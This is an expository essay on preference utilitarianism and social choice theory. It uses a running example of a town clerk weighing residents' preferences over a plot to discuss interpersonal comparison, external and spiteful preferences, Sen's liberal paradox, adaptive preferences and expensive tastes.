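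Greaves and Lederman think amnesia is unnecessary. They cite John Perry's story of noticing in a supermarket that someone was spilling sugar. He straightened the sack in his trolley only when he realised that he himself was making the mess. His new belief was about himself in a way that a belief about "John Perry" need not be, and a preference can be about oneself in the same way. A sick woman can also prefer to be well while knowing that she is sick, and Makena can likewise prefer being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena.

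Even if extended preferences make sense, people may not share them. Harsanyi thought they would, once descriptions of the alternatives included whatever had caused each person's tastes. John Broome's example of Olga and Neil casts doubt on this. Olga values understanding more than money, and would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes. Neil has the opposite preference. Both could know exactly how their upbringings produced these values and still disagree, because each would judge that history by their own values.

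The theorist then needs a rule for combining different people's extended preferences, and faces a problem like Arrow's. Adler proposed that one life is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Greaves and Lederman object that one person who regarded education as a curse could then prevent us from saying that an educated life is better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. In a large population, people would probably disagree about almost any pair of lives, so hardly any pairs would be comparable.

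They prove that the problem isn't peculiar to Adler's rule. Suppose a rule respects unanimous preferences, treats people alike, meets Arrow's independence condition and always keeps "better off than" transitive. If it also works for a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences, it gives everyone a veto, meaning that if even one person strictly prefers life A to life B, the rule can't rank B as better. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't require the rule to rank every pair of lives.

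Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence. This would encourage tactical voting in an election, but that objection doesn't apply here because nobody votes on who is better off. Borda's method would avoid the vetoes. But if the clerk is willing to treat an option's place in a ranking as a measure of welfare, she could use ordinary rankings and wouldn't need extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman think developing the Kemeny–Young rule is more promising. It chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with people's own rankings, counted over every pair and every person. The rule would need a version for utilities, since it ignores the strength of preferences.

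Their other paper describes a problem that would remain even with a good rule. Olga may think so little of bankers' values that she would rather be Neil working as an academic than Neil working as a banker, though Neil himself prefers banking. Disagreements of this kind can make the comparisons go in a circle. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer plan A to plan B for their own lives. Everyone, including both of them, would rather be Olga under B than Neil under A, and would rather be Neil under B than Olga under A. If each person's preferences decide what is better for her, and unanimous extended preferences decide the rest, then:

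1. Olga is better off under A than under B.
2. Olga under B is better off than Neil under A.
3. Neil is better off under A than under B.
4. Neil under B is better off than Olga under A.

Each life in this list is better than the next, and the last is better than the first. The theorist could let other people's preferences overrule Olga's about her own life, but this would abandon the preference-satisfaction theory. The theorist could instead say that rational people's extended preferences never conflict with the facts about who is better off. If rational people can still disagree as Olga and Neil do about academic and banking lives, most lives are again incomparable. If they can't, the theory is circular, because the facts about welfare depend on rational preferences, while a preference counts as rational only if it matches those facts.

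Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences aren't a promising basis for comparing people. They mention that we could instead accept as a basic fact that some people want things more strongly than others do. We often say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another. But it is hard to know when such a claim is true. Narens and Luce (1983) observe that as two people get to know each other, they increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger, and suspect that this is the main reason people believe in such comparisons. They argue that the agreement probably doesn't show that the two people's utilities are comparable.

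### The utility monster

A common unit would create a different problem. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose a thousand people each have a loaf of bread. Each person would lose 1 unit of welfare by giving up their loaf, and the monster would gain 5 units from every loaf, however many it had already eaten. If the monster took all the bread, the people would lose 1,000 units and the monster would gain 5,000, so a utilitarian should apparently let everyone else go hungry.

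Range normalisation prevents this. On the broad version, the monster can never gain more than 1 unit in total, which is what anyone gains by going from the worst thing that could happen to her to the best. But this assumes that nobody can have more at stake over a whole life than anybody else. If the monster really did gain more, the rule would leave the extra gain out of the comparison.

Hausman pointed out that if utility only records the order of a person's preferences, it makes no sense to say that the monster always gains more than others lose. The monster's preferences among gambles don't help, since they compare its gains only with one another. For Harsanyi, the claim would mean that an observer prefers a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the well-fed monster, and otherwise going hungry, to a world where everyone but the monster kept their bread. If hardly anyone would prefer that gamble,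 the monster is less of a threat to Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism than it first appears. But an observer might refuse the gamble only because she dislikes risk, which wouldn't show that the monster gains less than the others lose.

### Preference and urgency

Scanlon's objection doesn't depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. He imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man prefers the monument to the food, so the monument has higher utility for him however the clerk scales his numbers. Yet if he asks others for help, his claim to help with the monument seems weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

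Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and Urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's gains and losses subjective if it relies only on the preferences of those affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive results about how urgent people's claims are, and that we seem to use objective ones. He notes that theories of distributive justice and of rights, not just utilitarianism, need some way to compare benefits and sacrifices.

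A subjectivist can ask for whose sake we would give the man food rather than stone. If he could, he might sell the food and buy stone with the money. Stopping him would leave him with less of what he wants and go against Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. The subjectivist can also say that food usually seems urgent because nearly everyone wants it badly and a hungry person can do little else that she wants to do. An official who can't measure the strength of people's desires may do better with a list of basic needs. But this doesn't fully answer Scanlon, because we know what this man prefers and his claim to food still seems stronger.

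A better reply may be to separate a person's welfare from his claims on others. The monument might make the man's life go best even if other people owe him only food. They might reasonably refuse to let his religious ambitions determine how much they must give up. People with expensive tastes raise a similar issue. This reply is compatible with the preference theory of welfare but not with preference utilitarianism. Sobel made a similar concession when he exempted basic needs from his autonomy principle.

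Objective standards need a defence too. Someone has to decide which needs count as urgent, and the man might ask why food does and worship doesn't. If he is told that food is more important to a good life, he can reply that he disputes exactly that. Scanlon himself conceded that the reasons for using objective standards "seem inconclusive and possibly circular".

The distinction could change the decision about the plot. Suppose Ben repairs furniture and will lose his income without a workshop, while Ann wants the garden for pleasure. Even if her desire is stronger, Ben's claim may be more urgent. The clerk could also check Ben's accounts, which is easier than finding out how one of Ann's points compares with one of Ben's.

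## Preferences about other people's lives

Suppose the clerk finds a common scale she can defend, and it confirms her original points. Dee has gone and Cal knows about the lathe, so the garden leads the workshop 10 points to 7. Then a newcomer, Dan, sends in his form. He won't use the plot whatever the town builds, but he has an old grudge against Ann, and his preference that she lose has a strength of 4. The clerk adds his points to the workshop, which now wins 11 to 10.

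She could have produced the same one-point win by ignoring Dan and cutting Ann's 10 points to 6. If she had openly done that because somebody dislikes Ann, most people would have called it unfair. Yet a preference utilitarian who adds up every preference seems committed to the same result.

Dan's wish is an external preference, one about what other people do or get. Ronald Dworkin distinguished external from personal preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). The entry "Preference" in *The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy* gives an example in which my wish to be rich is personal, while my wish that someone else be poor is external. Kind wishes such as Dee's and many moral convictions are also external. Even if Ann's defeat would be good for Dan, the town may have no reason to give him that benefit.

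### Counting every desire

One answer, which Hare defends in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1982), is that Dan's 4 points count like anyone else's. On his method, someone making a moral decision imagines being in each affected person's position in turn, with that person's desires instead of her own. If the clerk imagines being Dan, she will want Ann to lose. She can't dismiss his desire just because she finds it ugly. Her distaste is one of her own desires, and she may count it only as the desire of one more affected person.

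Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that removing them would cause, his theory would require satisfying it. He thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. Similarly, he counts a sadist's desire to torture in proportion to its strength, but doubts that it would ever prevail, because the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or even a cure, and letting him have his way has enormous side effects.

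Hare also explains why imaginary cases in which the sadist wins still seem appalling. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At one level, people use general principles that they learned as children and can apply under stress. At the other, someone with unlimited time and complete knowledge works out what is right in a specific case. An archangel could always think in the second way. Ordinary people would often get it wrong, through ignorance or self-interest, so they do better with firm principles that they can't break without feeling repugnance. They should choose principles that suit the situations they are likely to meet. Our horror at the sadist is therefore no guide to a fantastic case that the principles were never meant to cover.

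On this view, the clerk might do best to adopt a rule against counting spite. If the residents knew she counted it, they would have a reason to exaggerate their grudges, and Ann would have a reason to fear making enemies. Over many decisions, the rule might satisfy more preferences than adding up every preference each time. But the case for the rule would depend entirely on these effects, so an archangel who knew that nobody would ever find out would count Dan's 4 points and build the workshop.

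Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, objects that a critic can construct the troubling cases without giving anyone fantastically intense desires, by increasing the number of people who hate and reducing the number of victims. Suppose that expelling a family of five would lower each member's welfare by 1,000 units and raise the welfare of each bigot in the town by 1 unit. With 5,001 bigots, expelling the family gives the higher total. Chang thinks that the violent ethnic hatreds in the world make such ratios less fanciful than Hare supposes.

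Hare could add the fear that other minorities would feel, but a larger number of bigots would outweigh that as well. His better reply is that desires must be informed and clear-headed, because much ethnic hatred rests on false beliefs and would end if people knew the facts. This reply doesn't help with Dan, who may know Ann perfectly well.

### Leaving out malice

In an essay in the same volume as Hare's, Harsanyi took the opposite view. He counted only informed preferences, but recognised that malicious preferences could be informed too, so he also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the social total. He argued that utilitarian obligations rest on goodwill and sympathy towards other people. The town's goodwill towards Dan can't oblige it to help him hurt Ann. Dan remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

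It is hard to see how a pure preference theory could justify ignoring Dan's wish for Ann's defeat. By Harsanyi's own principle of preference autonomy, if Dan's informed wants include her defeat, it is to that extent good for him. If we should promote what is good for people, we so far have no reason to leave it out. Harsanyi must also claim that we have no obligation to provide certain benefits. He can consistently use preferences to measure Dan's good and use goodwill to decide which goods the town should promote. But the appeal to goodwill is a moral principle that doesn't come from anybody's preferences.

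The appeal to goodwill is also open to dispute. Someone who sympathises with both Dan and Ann will want to relieve his frustration and to protect her, and Hare would say that impartial sympathy requires weighing one against the other. Harsanyi instead assumes that a person of goodwill refuses to take part in hostility at all. Many people would recognise that as real goodwill, but partly because they already think Dan's aim is wrong.

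It is also unclear which preferences about other people's lives should count. A worker who resents a colleague for bribing his way to a promotion seems to have a complaint that others should hear. Harsanyi mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson wanted to respect only "legitimate" interests but offered no clear formal criterion for them. Harsanyi had none either, and thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

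His filter removes hostile preferences but keeps benevolent ones. Before Cal learned about the lathe, the filter would have let Dee's wish decide the matter. Dworkin thinks Dee's kindness to Ann was unfair to Ben and Cal.

### Dworkin's argument from equality

On Dworkin's account, utilitarianism is attractive because it seems to treat people as equals, weighing everyone's preferences on the same scale by their intensity alone. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin asks us to imagine a constitution under which the preferences of one woman, Sarah, count twice. Nobody would accept this as equal treatment. Now imagine a neutral constitution in a community where many people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count twice. If officials include that wish in their calculations, Sarah will get far more than she otherwise would, and the neutral constitution will be no better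 than the biased one. Dee did the same for Ann on a small scale, since her 4 points in effect counted Ann's 10 points 1.4 times.

Dworkin had earlier called this a form of double counting. Sarah's preferences count once as her own and again through the preferences of people who want her to have what she wants.

A utilitarian can reply that he counts the disappointment Sarah's admirers will feel if she doesn't get more, just as he counts any other disappointment, without agreeing that she deserves more. Dworkin answers with the case of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, because of who they are. A utilitarian can be neutral between people who enjoy poetry and people who enjoy push-pin, a children's game, because neither taste is a theory of what people are entitled to. The Nazi's preference expresses such a theory, and that theory contradicts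 utilitarianism. If utilitarianism is true, officials have a duty to defeat the Nazi's theory, so they can't also have a duty to satisfy his preference as energetically as anyone else's.

This may not be a strict contradiction. If the Nazi's preference prevailed in the calculation, it would be because it was strong and widespread, and the utilitarian would still deny the Nazi's belief that Jews are entitled to less. Dworkin allows that someone could avoid the problem by using utilitarianism only to choose a constitution, with Nazis and utilitarians equally entitled to the one they prefer. He replies that most utilitarians offer a full theory of justice, not just a way to choose one. But even a consistent utilitarian has to tell Ann that she is an equal and that her share depends on how well her neighbours like her.

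Dworkin's remedy is a set of rights, or "trumps", that override the utilitarian total. One protects people from losing goods or opportunities because others care less about them or think they should have less. Another, the right of moral independence, protects people from losing out because others think their way of life is degrading. He applies it to a majority that wants to ban pornography even in private. If the ban would raise total satisfaction only because the total includes the majority's opinions about how other people should live, the total doesn't justify the ban. The first right would protect Ann from Dan's grudge, and it would also have protected Ben from Dee's fondness for Ann.

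### Hart's reply

In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino (1992) includes in *Rights*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised an earlier version of the argument. If some people want a swimming pool and a neighbour who doesn't swim supports them, Hart sees no double counting, because each person's preference counts once. If officials threw out the neighbour's preference, they would be undercounting him.

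Dworkin replied that this would be a fair complaint about votes. If a man casts his only vote for Sarah and officials discard it, he has no influence left. But if he reports a preference for Sarah's success, his preferences for himself still count in full, so he has more influence in total than someone who doesn't care about Sarah. That is true, but it is also true of anyone who wants a lot of things for himself. A man with six hobbies has more influence on a utilitarian calculation than a man with one, and Dworkin doesn't regard this as unequal treatment. In the end he didn't insist on the phrase "double counting", and said he had meant it as a summary of the argument.

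Hostile preferences fit the phrase even less well, since Dan isn't repeating anybody's wish about the plot. Hart took Dworkin's real complaint to be that when contempt decides the outcome against a minority, the outcome treats its members as inferior. He replied that this need not follow, since the outcome might show only that they are too few and could win later if they changed enough minds. He added that when England relaxed its law against homosexual relationships in 1967, the external preferences of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive. It would be strange to say that counting those preferences failed to treat anyone as an equal. Hart concluded that if some external preferences are objectionable, it is because they deny liberty or respect, not because they are external. That diagnosis fits Harsanyi's narrower filter better than Dworkin's.

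Dworkin answered that the message depends on how officials justify the decision. If they had good evidence that some sexual practice led to violent crime, they could tell the minority that its interests must, regrettably, give way to other people's safety. But if they can justify the ban only by counting the majority's disgust, the minority loses because others find its way of life disgusting. This distinction is persuasive in Ann's case. If she loses to Ben and Cal, it's because they wanted the plot more. But if Dan's preference decides the outcome, she loses because he dislikes her, and counting that preference only once does little to remedy this.

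Hart's further objection is harder to answer. If rights exist to counteract prejudice in a utilitarian calculation, a liberty would stop being a right once the prejudice against it died out. Dworkin's argument would also give people no rights against a tyrant who never claimed to be promoting the general welfare. Personal preferences can threaten liberty too, as when people want to suppress speech that endangers their prosperity. Hart thought that some liberties are too precious to depend on how many people oppose them, whatever the source of those people's preferences. Dworkin's filter is therefore not enough to protect freedom of speech or religion. But Hart's alternative doesn't help Ann, who still seems to have a complaint about Dan even though nobody has a basic liberty to a garden.

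### Separating personal from external preferences

Critics have also doubted whether personal and external preferences can be clearly separated. Hart describes how Dworkin handled two difficult cases. A white man who wants only white company has a preference about his own life, but it depends on prejudice against black people, so Dworkin classed it as external. A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black applicants has a personal preference if he wants this only as a means to improve his own chances. The second man's wish would therefore count, though it would do the same harm as the first man's prejudice.

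Many preferences are partly about one's own life and partly about other people's. A woman who wants to ban indecent advertisements from her street may despise the people who buy pornography. She may also care about what sexual life is like for her and her children, which is a concern about her own life. Dworkin thinks no amount of research would show how much of her preference comes from each, because the words we use to identify motives, including our own, aren't precise enough.

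He considers discarding every mixed preference, but this would be unfair to people like her, whose ambitions for their own lives would count for nothing. He proposes instead that mixed preferences may justify a restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. A law could confine pornography shops to certain districts if customers had to travel no farther than people who shop for stereo equipment or diamonds. It couldn't forbid the shops to mail their goods in plain brown wrappers, because the only purpose would be to embarrass the customers.

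Dan might learn to disguise his spite. If he lived next door to the plot, he could say that gardeners are noisy, which might be partly true. The clerk would then have to decide how many of his 4 points concerned noise. She wouldn't need an exact figure, because the workshop would win only if the number were above 3.

### Laundering preferences

If the town gave Ann a right to the garden, that would be an imprecise way to deal with Dan, because it would also protect her from Ben, who only wants a workshop. If the clerk instead removes Dan's 4 points, Ben's and Cal's claims stay as they were and Ann wins by 10 to 7.

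Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that utilitarians' critics turn to rights too early, and that we should first see whether we can clean up the preferences that seem dirty. He objects to arguments like Sen's, which compares two policies. In one, the government takes money from a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one. Suppose that each person ends up with the same utility either way, say 7 for the poor person and 8 for the rich one. A welfarist then has to judge the two outcomes equally good, so Sen concludes that we need information about something other than utility.

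According to Chang, Goodin replies that information about why people want things is still information about their utilities. Social choice theorists overlook it because they usually reduce a person's preferences to a ranking or a set of numbers. The 4 on Dan's form doesn't show that he holds a grudge, and the clerk needs to know about the grudge before she can decide what to do with the number.

Which filter to use depends on what the total is for. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, suggests that if we want to know what is good for people, we should count the preferences they would have if they were rational, well informed and self-interested. If we want to know what they think is morally best, we should count only impartial preferences. Dan's grudge fails both tests. A resident's wish that the plot go to whichever children in the town have nowhere to play could fail the first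 test but pass the second.

People can also have reasons of their own to want a filter. Dan may be ashamed of his grudge and wish he didn't have it. If so, the clerk respects one of his preferences by ignoring another. Or he may be content to hate Ann, but see that a rule against counting spite would protect him when the town next decides something he cares about. In either case, a preference theorist can defend the filter without appealing to any value that Dan rejects.

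This defence does not work if Dan is proud of his grudge and confident that nobody dislikes him, because the clerk can then exclude his points only on moral grounds, as Harsanyi did. She also gains a power she could abuse, since an official who favours the garden may be quick to find malice in the workshop's supporters. It would be safer for the town to agree on the filter before anyone knows which side it will help.

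### Moral convictions as inputs

Suppose another resident, Eve, believes the town took the plot unlawfully from a family that still wants it back. She therefore opposes both the garden and the workshop, with a strength of 3. On Hare's theory, a moral ideal is a kind of desire, so the clerk should add Eve's 3 points to the case for returning the land.

This seems to misunderstand her. If Eve is right, the town should return the plot even though 3 points is less than 10. If she is wrong, her conviction adds nothing to the family's claim. Either way, the strength of her feeling doesn't matter. The town would have less reason to give Ann a garden if she lost her taste for gardening, but Eve doesn't think it would have less reason to return stolen land if she stopped caring about it.

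Dworkin makes a related distinction between treating a conviction as data and offering it as an argument. The liberals who campaigned for reform in the 1960s argued that the existing law was unjust, not that it should change because many people wanted it to. Their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed with them, though reform would then have been impossible in practice. Dworkin doesn't object to people voting on their convictions. Without such votes, he says, a democracy couldn't adopt welfare programmes, foreign aid or conservation for later generations. He objects only when officials treat a conviction's popularity as evidence that it is just.

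Hare could respond that the clerk has no direct access to the moral truth. She knows that Eve believes one thing and Ann another, and if she acts on her own opinion, she gives it a weight that she denies to theirs. This is a good reason to put some questions to a vote, but not to add Eve's points to Ann's, because voting and adding up welfare have different purposes. Adler distinguishes the two. Theorists who add up interests assume that satisfying a person's suitably filtered preferences makes her better off. A voting rule doesn't need that assumption, and it can respect unanimous preferences whether people vote from self-interest or on principle.

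Adler's main subject is a third way of combining preferences. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what idealised advisers would prefer. Roderick Firth, for example, proposed that an act is right if any impartial, dispassionate observer who knew all the non-moral facts would approve of it. If several advisers could meet such a standard and still disagree, the theorist needs a rule for deriving the moral facts from their preferences.

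Adler looks for a rule that respects unanimity, treats the advisers alike, meets Arrow's independence condition and works for every possible combination of their rankings. With more than two options, only one rule qualifies. Under that rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. If 99 advisers ranked returning the plot above keeping it and one ranked keeping it higher, neither option would be morally better than the other.

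The problem disappears if ideal advisers always agree, but Adler questions whether they must. A theorist could also drop the independence condition and consider other rules. But even if moral facts are made of preferences, nothing so far supports the clerk's method of adding up points for strength. To assess Eve's conviction, the other residents need to look at her evidence about who owned the land.

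### Prude, Lewd and one book

External preferences cause trouble even when nobody adds up preferences. In 1970, Sen described two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of a book that Prude considers obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks the experience would do Prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

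| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose a society respects liberty at least to the extent that each person decides whether he himself reads the book. It also accepts the weak Pareto principle, so it follows any preference that everyone shares. It then has to rank the outcomes as follows:

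1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Prude's. It is better that nobody reads it.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's. It is better that Lewd reads it.
3. Both of them would rather have Prude read the book than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, it is better that Prude reads it.

So Prude's reading the book is better than Lewd's reading it, which is better than nobody's reading it, which is better than Prude's reading it. Whatever the society chooses, another option is better. Sen proved that any procedure that respects the Pareto principle and lets at least two people each decide one private matter produces such cycles for some sets of preferences. Unlike the proof of Arrow's theorem, Sen's proof doesn't use the independence condition.

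Sen responded by denying that the Pareto principle holds universally. Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book instead of Lewd, but only because each wants to control what the other reads. Filtering out external preferences would remove the conflict. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it. Both would then prefer that Lewd read it instead of Prude, so their unanimous preference is reversed, and the best outcome is the one that respects both men's liberty.

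Nozick thought it a mistake to treat rights as part of a social ranking. On his view, Prude and Lewd exercise their rights first, and society ranks only the options that remain. Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd reads it, and there is no cycle. But both would prefer another outcome they could have had, so this solution also violates the Pareto principle.

Chang tries to keep both principles by letting people give up their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone, and each would be using his liberty to get something he wants more. In practice, Prude has good reason to skip the pages once Lewd has kept his side of the bargain. Somebody would have to watch Prude read, which few liberals would welcome.

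Chang wants to answer a more general challenge from the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They claim that anyone who cares about something besides individual utilities must sometimes recommend what is worse for everybody. Filtering out spite seems to have this result. Suppose Ann comes to dislike Dan as much as he dislikes her, and the town can build each of them a parking space. Each values having a space at 1 but values the other's going without at 2, so both would prefer that the town build neither space. If the clerk filters out their spite, she will build both.

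Chang gives the Pareto principle priority and applies fairness only when people's preferences conflict. He admits that the resulting rankings break some conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose, but he considers them too restrictive. On his approach, the town would not build the parking spaces, because neither Ann nor Dan objects to that. It could still ignore Dan's grudge when it decides about the plot, because Ann does object in that case.

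Whether this result is right depends on why we wanted to exclude spiteful preferences. If the aim was to protect the victims of spite, they can waive that protection, and the clerk has no reason to insist on parking spaces. If Harsanyi was right that malicious preferences shouldn't count, they still shouldn't count when two people hold them towards each other, and the clerk should build the parking spaces.

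## Preferences shaped by circumstances or by design

The residents have so far come to the clerk with their preferences already formed, but what a town builds or refuses to build also affects what its residents want. Suppose Fay plays the cello, and her preference for a town practice room has a strength of 10. The council turns her down every year until she stops minding and writes 0 on her form. If the clerk counts only Fay's current preferences, refusing her again involves no loss of welfare, but only because the council has refused her so often.

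### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1982) calls it adaptive preference formation when people stop wanting something because they can't have it. His title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox's preference can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, because it was caused by his not being able to have them.

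Adaptation is easy to confuse with learning. A farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city may come to prefer it once he lives there. Going back to the farm would restore his old preference if he had only got used to the city, but not, by itself, if he had learned what city life is like. Learning is no problem for a utilitarian who counts informed preferences. But if the labourer would come to prefer whichever place he lived in, we can't use his ranking of the two to decide where he should live. Elster adds that gaining experience can have drawbacks. Children who spent every other year in the countryside would make a better-informed choice between town and country, but he thinks they would have less character.

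People can also change their wants on purpose, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. A man who misses a promotion may find himself thinking that the top job wasn't worth having, which is adaptation, or he may set out to enjoy the free time that his present job leaves him, which Elster calls character planning. Character planning starts from a desire about one's own desires, while adaptation is unintended. Adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, and it often goes too far, so that they want even less than they could get. Character planning usually makes them think more of what they can have. If the man tells himself that his bosses were afraid of his ability, he has misjudged the situation without changing his view of what is worth having, so he is doing neither.

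Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want, but he offers some clues. If someone is free not to do what he wants to do, and knows it, then a lack of options didn't produce the want. A change in someone's options also shouldn't reverse his ranking of other things. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries shouldn't switch to preferring strawberries when he gives up on grapes. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last.

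### Whether the Industrial Revolution made people worse off

Elster uses Britain's Industrial Revolution to show why the origin of wants matters to utilitarians. Suppose that before industrialisation people wanted little and got most of it, for a total satisfaction of 100. Industry then raised their incomes but raised their wants faster, so the total fell to 70. They wouldn't have gone back, because the old way of life would have scored only 40 when judged by their new wants. A still richer society would have scored 90.

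A utilitarian who uses only rankings can't say whether the change was good, because people preferred the old society before the change and the new one after it. A utilitarian who uses cardinal utilities can compare 100 with 70, and must conclude that Britain should have stayed as it was. Elster finds this unacceptable, because he thinks a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of welfare, and that we wouldn't want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

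A utilitarian could reply that people were frustrated because they expected too much. *The American Soldier*, a study of the United States Army, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. One explanation was that frequent promotions made soldiers too hopeful. Frustration based on a false belief might not count against industrialisation, just as enthusiasm based on a false belief about a lathe didn't count in favour of Cal's workshop. Elster answers that even someone who knows his chances are modest may become acutely dissatisfied. But he isn't sure this settles the matter, and concedes that his argument has a gap here.

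His example is also a better objection to utilitarianism than to the preference theory of welfare. Someone could agree that people were better off before industrialisation and still think the change was worth it for the sake of their autonomy. To challenge the theory of welfare, a critic must claim that people who have adapted to very little are badly off, even though they have what they want.

### People who have stopped wanting more

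Amartya Sen argues that people who have been deprived for a long time, such as landless labourers and housewives whose husbands dominate them, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies because hoping for more would only make them miserable. He cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were generally more deprived. The survey was about health, not preferences, but it suggests that people's complaints may reveal little about their condition.

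In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum and Sen conclude that a society should also ask what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can eat well, read and take part in politics.

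A defender of informed preferences has a good answer to Nussbaum's example. If the women hadn't known what dirty water was doing to them, their earlier contentment was uninformed, and the programme helped them learn. This answer works less well for a woman who knows exactly what she is missing and has resigned herself to doing without it.

But discounting her preference could insult her. She has already had fewer options than other people, and now an official tells her that her view of her own life doesn't count. An official could use the same reasoning to dismiss disabled people who say that their lives are going well. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many preferences of this kind are rational. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to her options, but swimming still seems to benefit her. Bruckner's test is whether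 the person would endorse the preference on reflection. A lifetime of deprivation can affect what people endorse as well as what they want, which weakens this test.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that deprived people have lost the ability to judge for themselves. A woman who lets the men of her family eat first may want food as much as ever, but eat last because she has good reason to fear losing their support. Khader is concerned only with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She wants aid workers to discuss such preferences with the people who hold them instead of overruling them. This seems a reasonable way to avoid insulting those people, but it relies on an account of flourishing that doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

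The clerk could take a similar approach with Fay. Changing the 0 on her form back to 10 would be presumptuous, since she may simply have grown tired of the cello. But the clerk could tell her that a room is now possible, or lend her one for a month, and then ask her again.

### Expensive tastes

People who adapt need fewer resources to be satisfied, but people can also develop more expensive tastes. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Dworkin imagines a society that has made everyone's welfare equal. One member, Louis, then deliberately cultivates a taste for something expensive, such as rare wine and plovers' eggs. He now needs more money to have the same welfare as before, so equal welfare seems to require others to pay for his new taste.

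Suppose the town divides 200 dollars between Fay and Ben, and each gets one unit of welfare from every 10 dollars. With 100 dollars each, they both have 10 units. Fay then trains her ear until only expensive concerts please her, and she needs 30 dollars for each unit. To keep their welfare equal, the town has to give her 150 dollars and Ben 50. Each then has 5 units, so Ben has lost half his welfare because Fay changed her taste.

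Dworkin concluded that justice requires equal resources, not equal welfare. Fay and Ben would each keep 100 dollars, and Fay would pay for her new taste herself. A utilitarian wouldn't reward her either, because total welfare is highest if all 200 dollars go to Ben. But leaving Fay with nothing seems too harsh, especially if her needs became expensive because of illness rather than choice.

Richard Arneson answered Dworkin in 1989 by proposing that people should have equal opportunities for welfare. On this view, Fay has no claim to compensation if she could have gone on enjoying cheap music and chose not to, because she had the same opportunity as Ben. She may have a claim if she couldn't have avoided her taste. G. A. Cohen made a similar distinction in the same year, though he used a broader measure of advantage than welfare. In his example, Paul loves expensive photography and hates cheap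 fishing. Cohen thought Paul had a claim to help if he couldn't reasonably have avoided this taste.

Dworkin objected that people don't usually regard their own tastes and ambitions as bad luck, except for cravings they would rather not have. Cohen replied that Paul can be glad to love photography and still regret that it costs so much. This seems right, but it makes the clerk's job harder, because before she can decide who should pay for Fay's concerts, she has to find out whether Fay chose her taste or grew up with parents who took her to a concert every week.

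### Parfit's addictive drug

Someone could also create a desire in order to satisfy it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit imagines offering you an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, although the desire would become very painful if you waited more than an hour. You will always have enough of the drug and will otherwise live as you do now.

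Suppose your desire for each daily injection has a strength of 8, and your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 3 every day. If we add satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, each day of addiction adds 8 − 3 = 5 to your welfare, or more than 18,000 over ten years. Parfit calls theories that add up desires in this way summative, and finds it implausible that the drug would improve your life.

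If we excluded desires that a person would prefer not to have, we would exclude the desire of someone in severe pain for it to stop. She would prefer not to have that desire, because if she didn't mind the sensation it wouldn't be painful. But if her desire didn't count, being in pain couldn't be bad for her. Parfit therefore prefers a global theory, which counts only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured, so a global theory implies that the drug makes your life worse.

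Parfit also compares fifty wonderful years with an endless life that is barely worth living. The small satisfactions of the endless life would eventually add up to a larger total, but he would prefer the fifty years.

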